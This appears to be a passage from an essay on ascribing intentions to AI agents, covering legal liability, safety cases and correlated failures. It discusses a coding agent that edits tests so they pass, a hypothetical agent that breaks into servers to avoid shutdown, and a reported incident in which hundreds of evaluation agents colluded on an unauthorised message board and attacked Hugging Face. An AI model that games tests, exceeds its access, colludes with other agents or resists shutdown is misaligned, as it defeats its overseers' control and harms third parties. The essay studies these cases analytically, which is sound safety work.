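If a court or an expert finds that an AI agent acted on its own intention, its developer might blame the agent, and some evidence suggests that people would accept this. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo, in which people who perceived a mind in an AI system blamed it more and held the human less accountable. But in Carro and Lagnado's own experiments, participants still rated the developer as a major cause even when the AI had chosen to commit the crime.

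In law, an employee's intention doesn't usually excuse the employer. If a salesperson lies to win a contract, the company is generally liable for the lie. Gervais and Nay would apply the same principle to AI agents. They argue that giving an agent more discretion should increase the company's liability, because the company chose to delegate.

But the employment analogy could also excuse a company from liability. Under the American Law Institute's rules on agency, an employer isn't automatically liable for an employee's independent course of conduct if the employee didn't intend it to serve any purpose of the employer, as when a delivery driver takes the van to settle a private quarrel. The coding agent's edit wouldn't fit this exception, because the agent was carrying out the programmer's task, however badly. An agent that broke into another firm's servers to avoid being shut down would fit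 it better. Its company might then owe less because the agent had strayed further from its assigned task.

That would be a bad result, because a victim can at least sue the driver, but an AI system has no money and can't be a defendant. Courts that ascribe intentions to AI agents should therefore reject this excuse from companies, or make them liable regardless of what the agent was trying to do.

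### Would denying it leave nobody liable?

Gervais and Nay fear that if the law gives an AI system's conduct no legal significance, each person involved will use the system's autonomy as an excuse. This is a good objection to rules that require someone's intent. It is weaker against Ayres and Balkin, because a developer who released an unsafe system has failed to take reasonable care even if the system was autonomous.

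Objective standards can still leave a victim without compensation. If the developer and the deployer both took reasonable care, neither has been negligent, and the victim bears the loss. The problem comes from requiring fault, so it would remain even if everyone agreed that the system had intentions. Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance, compensation funds, or holding businesses liable, without proof of fault, for the risks they create.

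It can also be hard to find the people involved. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that legal personhood for AI is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve this. Non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to companies and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom the authorities can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) notes that in recent security incidents reported by OpenAI and Anthropic, nobody has ascribed the systems' unauthorised actions to a particular agent, either the company or individual developers. That is a reason to decide in advance who must answer for a system, though it doesn't show that nobody is liable for these incidents.

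A liable company may also be unable to pay. In October 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reported that Character.AI was bankrupt. A future claimant with a strong case against such a company might recover little, which is an argument for insurance whether or not machines have intentions.

### Widening the boundary

If we treat the coding agent as a single session, the people most obviously connected with the edit are the programmer who made the request and the developer who trained the model. If we draw the boundary more widely, we also include the choices of the *deployer*, the organisation that puts a system to use. For example, the programmer's employer might run the agent in a loop until all the tests pass, let it write to any file and release its changes without review.

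| What we count as the system | Whose choices it includes | What an investigator should find out |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | The developer's | Did testing show that the model edits failing tests? |
| One session | The programmer's as well | Did her request make clear what the tests were for? |
| The model with its scaffold and permissions | The deployer's as well | Why could the agent change the tests without anyone noticing? |
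| The whole billing service | Those of the staff who check invoices as well | Why did nobody catch the overcharging? |

The deployer's loop helped make the agent persistent, and the deployer's permissions allowed it to make the edit. So if we ascribe the intention to the model together with its scaffold, we are ascribing it partly to the deployer's own work. The deployer can hardly treat the agent's determination to pass the tests as an outside event.

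Claimants also have a practical reason to consider claims against companies other than the one that runs a system. According to Gulf News, Google was connected to the Garcia case through a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI, whose founders it also hired.

Drawing a wider boundary doesn't make everyone inside it liable. The employer's lawyers could still argue that the employer had reviewed the agent properly or that the developer had concealed a known fault. But the choice of boundary may influence a jury before it hears those arguments. In Carro and Lagnado's fifth experiment, with 160 participants, the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the user an average causality rating of 25.0, compared with 50.9 for the same request when the story described a single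 AI system. A lawyer could therefore make a client look less responsible by describing the AI system in more detail.

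## What do these ascriptions contribute to safety assurance?

Unlike a court, which usually considers past harm, a safety case concerns harm that might happen. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that the systems don't pose unacceptable risk. Deployment here includes use inside the company that built the system.

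Suppose the developer of the coding agent wants to let it repair billing software without anyone reviewing its changes. Clymer and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of argument for a safety case, and three apply here. The developer could argue that the agent is unable to do serious harm, for example because it can't release its own changes. The developer could also argue that other controls would catch any harm, such as a second set of tests that the agent never sees. Or the developer could argue that the agent is trustworthy and wouldn't cheat even if it could.

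The third argument is directly about the agent's goals, and the other two often depend on claims about those goals. A test of an agent's abilities will understate them if the agent has a reason to hold back, and a control that catches careless mistakes may fail against an agent that looks for ways around it.

### Misread instruction or pursuit of the score

The programmer's agent may have changed the totals because it thought she wanted the tests to match the function. Or it may have understood her and pursued a passing result anyway. The two explanations predict different behaviour in conditions that the developer can set up:

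| New condition | If the agent misread the request | If it was pursuing the score |
|---|---|---|
| The request says that the tests are right and must not change | It repairs the function | It leaves the tests alone, but may write code that returns the three expected totals |
| The agent knows that its score will come from other tests, which it can't see | It still edits the visible tests | It repairs the function, which is now the best way to pass |
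| The request is clear, but the repair is impossible | It reports that it can't do it | It looks for another way to pass |

If the agent misread the request, the developer should make the request clearer or explain what the tests are for. If the agent was pursuing the score, the developer should change what training rewards and use a measure of success that the agent can't alter.

The wrong remedy can appear to work. Suppose the developer rewrites the request and the agent stops editing test files. The agent may have misread the original request, but an agent that pursues the score might also stop because another way to raise it is now safer. The developer would have to check whether the invoices are correct, not just whether the test files are unchanged.

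### When a thousand copies fail together

Developers usually deploy more than one copy of an agent. Suppose 1,000 copies each carry out one repair a day, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing badly. On average, one copy fails badly each day. The copies might fail independently, or they might fail only when some trigger affects all of them, such as a new date format in every customer's files, which has a 0.1% chance of appearing on any given day.

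| | Independent failures | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no copy fails | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | About 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | $10^{-3000}$ | 0.1% |

The average number of failures is the same, but only the shared trigger creates a real chance of total failure. The shared trigger also makes the system look safer during testing. Over 1,000 days, the copies carry out a million repairs. If they fail independently, about 1,000 of those repairs will go wrong, but with the shared trigger there is a 37% chance that none will.

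A developer that saw a million clean repairs and treated them as independent could claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 3 in a million. But the trigger could have appeared only once a day, on 1,000 days, so the evidence supports only a limit of about 3 in 1,000.

Checking one copy with another has the same weakness. If each copy fails one time in a thousand and the failures are independent, both will fail one time in a million. If the same trigger makes both fail, they will both fail one time in a thousand, and the second copy adds no protection.

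When many copies of a system fail together, they don't necessarily share a goal. A shared goal could be the cause. If training has given every copy the aim of passing tests by any route, a new kind of task that makes cheating easy could lead them all to cheat at once. But a shared misreading would have the same effect, as would a fault in the scaffold, an out-of-date document that every copy reads, or a message that spreads a mistake from one copy to the rest.

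### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many copies did misbehave together while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use one specified weakness to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

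According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI's first account was that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes instead that the agents seem to have been mainly seeking information about how the automated scorer worked.

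Part of the evidence is what the agents stood to gain. Many had impossible tasks because the specified weakness couldn't be used to break into the program. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30–40% of its programs. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required data without breaking in, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject data obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer actually made no such check.

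METR also used an AI system to classify the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents, all of which joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
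| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI system judged that about 60 of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or records. METR thinks these two motives are often hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer.

Misreading the instructions does not explain the attack well. The instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they used anything else. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found agents that acknowledged going beyond the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found none that thought the attack was part of the task. One agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious.

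Pursuit of the score fits better, but for some agents the goal seems to have been the group's success rather than their own. These agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own attempts. Several of them believed that they had already lost any chance of passing, so they may have had little to lose, but an instance that wanted only its own pass would still have had no reason to help. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain this, but METR did not investigate their training.

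### How confident is the finding about motive?

METR calls its answers preliminary and gives several reasons for caution. It did not have time to check the classifications of the 100 agents in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, did most of the analysis and also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that the model had lied. The classifications also rely on reasoning traces, which may leave out what guided an action.

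The best test would have been to restore an agent to the moment before it joined, tell it that the scorer would not read its transcript, and see whether it still took part. METR could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and closed access even to its own researchers. The finding therefore rests on the agents' situation, their written reasons and their actions, without an experiment that changes one of these and holds the others fixed. This is reasonable evidence for a motive, and METR's hedged wording ("seemed") fits the strength of that evidence.

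Commenters on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to the terms of the investigation. OpenAI limited it to seven questions and a short period, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states in the report that it took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It also states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

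The limits on the scope of METR's investigation matter most for a safety case. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A developer would need to answer all three questions before it could argue that a similar model was safe. The Decoder reports that METR has separately urged companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

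The incident also shows how hard it is to isolate a common cause. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. They may have shared a goal, but they were also taking the same flawed test, reading the same messages and relying on the same false belief about the scorer. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single model. Correcting the false belief might have prevented this attack without changing any agent's goals.

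### Anecdotes and mentalistic language

Researchers use "scheming" for the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that a system's developers didn't intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers were too quick to attribute human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. In one case, Herbert Terrace, who led a project that taught a chimpanzee named Nim to sign, found from video recordings that Nim often repeated what his teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming risks repeating the ape researchers' mistakes.

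People make this kind of mistake easily. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall an experiment in which viewers saw pursuit, fear and escape in the movements of a few geometric shapes. They propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for a similar effect, in which people perceive a mind behind fluent language as they might see a face in a cloud. Knowing that the writer is a machine may not prevent it. The transcripts from the Hugging Face incident are full of exclamations and appeals to honour, so an investigator reading them is especially exposed to this effect.

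Mentalistic language can also make a claim sound broader than its evidence. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says that AI models now have "the means, the motive, and the opportunity" to start small unauthorised deployments inside AI companies in pursuit of their own independent goals. A motive that appears during one test is much narrower than an independent goal. An agent may search for information about a scorer because of its present task, without having any goal it would pursue elsewhere.

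Researchers can answer part of the criticism by collecting better examples. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for clear, reproducible cases of agents that pursued unintended or unsafe goals. It received 295 submissions, nine of which won awards. Anyone can rerun a reproducible case and change its details, which is impossible with an anecdote about something a chatbot once said. But entrants went looking for these cases, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such behaviour occurs.

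An incident with 700 participants is far more than an anecdote for some purposes, since METR could count how many agents gave each reason. But the agents influenced one another and were mostly copies of the same model, so as evidence of what such a model tends to do, the incident is closer to a single, very well documented case than to 700 independent observations.

The complaint about language is easier to answer, because a researcher can state what each ascription predicts. "The agents wanted to understand the scorer" could mean, among other things, that they would have lost interest in Hugging Face once someone gave them the scorer's code. Some of their behaviour fits this prediction. One of the main coordinators of the message board had hoped to find a link to its practice program, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found none. However, METR adds that the coordinator's run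 may just have been ending.

Summerfield and colleagues were asking for more rigorous research. Their criticism gives developers no reason to assume that their models don't scheme, because evidence too weak to show that a model pursues hidden goals may also be too weak to show that it doesn't. A developer whose safety case says that a model isn't scheming has to support that claim, just as a journalist would have to support the claim that it is.

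### A safe model in a different system

A safety case for a model can fail when someone changes the system around it. Suppose the developer has tested the coding agent in single sessions, without internet access, and found that it never caused serious harm. The table shows which parts of that case would need new evidence.

| Addition | What the earlier tests took for granted | What could now happen |
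|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent could change only a few files | It can reach other systems when its usual means fail |
| Memory | Every session started afresh | A plan or a mistake can carry over into later sessions |
| Other agents | Instructions came only from the user | Another agent can give it a new task |

These additions can matter even if the weights stay the same. At first, the Hugging Face agents had only the tasks that OpenAI had set. Once they found the message board, they began to receive requests and assignments from one another. Whether a model pursues only the goals in its prompt therefore depends partly on who can add to its context.

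A group may also be able to do things that none of its members can do alone. An agent in ExploitGym stopped running once it had submitted its work, so it could never learn how the scorer had treated that work, but it could arrange for information to reach agents that were still running. METR believes that even very long-lived agents of similar ability could not have reached some of the group's results alone. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed what the group could do, however many times OpenAI repeated the tests.

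Changes to the system around a model can also improve safety. OpenAI reports that it replayed a small set of situations in which a model had previously taken misaligned actions, this time with a monitor that could pause the session and alert the user. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. This supports a claim about the model and monitor together, but not that the model's goals had improved. The test was also fairly easy, because the designers presumably knew what had gone wrong in those situations, whereas an agent with a standing aim might try something new.

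Some of OpenAI's rules already allow for a case going out of date. The company assesses its most capable models in safety reports. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. It must also consider whether the reports need updating at least every six months.

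It also matters which systems need a safety case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that come from bypassing oversight. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a safety case prepared for a public launch would have come too late. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month after the attack, said the company was strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

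A safety case would be easier to keep up to date if it listed the conditions under which each claim was tested. For the coding agent, one entry might read: "The agent does not edit tests to make them pass. This was checked in single sessions, with no memory and no messages from other agents." Anyone who later gave the agent a memory would then know which claim was no longer supported.

### Ascribing too much or too little

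Freire and colleagues describe an argument by Justin Barrett, who studies the cognitive origins of religion, that evolution favoured people who saw agents everywhere. Mistaking a rustling bush for a predator wastes a little time, but failing to notice a real predator can be fatal. One could argue that developers should likewise assume the worst about their models' goals.

But over-ascription causes problems too. A developer that blames a hidden goal may spend months on retraining when a clearer instruction would have been enough, or may overlook an ordinary cause, such as a test in which a third of the tasks are impossible. People also over-ascribe good goals as readily as bad ones, which can make them less careful. A user who thinks the coding agent cares about her customers may stop checking the invoices. Describing a model as honest in a safety case because it sounds honest is the same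 mistake.

The danger of under-ascription is that people won't notice a system working against them. The main example in Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* is a program that recommends videos and learns to maximise the time people spend watching. It has no body and acts only in response to its users, so it lacks the features by which people usually recognise an agent. But it learns, adapts to each user and pursues its objective effectively. If someone has decided to be asleep by eleven, the program does better on its objective when she stays up watching. If she thinks of it as just a list of videos, she is unlikely to be on her guard.

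Crook calls a system adversarial towards a person if it behaves as if it were maximising something that depends on her acting against her own considered goals. The system need not represent those goals or intend to defeat them. A developer can therefore guard against this kind of harm without first settling whether the system has intentions.

How sure a developer needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Suppose a coding agent that pursued the score would cause $50,000 of overcharging. Hidden tests would prevent this for $100, and retraining would prevent it for $20,000. The hidden tests are worth paying for if there is more than a 0.2% chance that the agent pursues the score. Retraining, if it were the only remedy, would be worth paying for if the chance were more than 40%. A developer should therefore be at least 99.8% sure that the agent does not pursue the score before dropping the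 hidden tests to save money.
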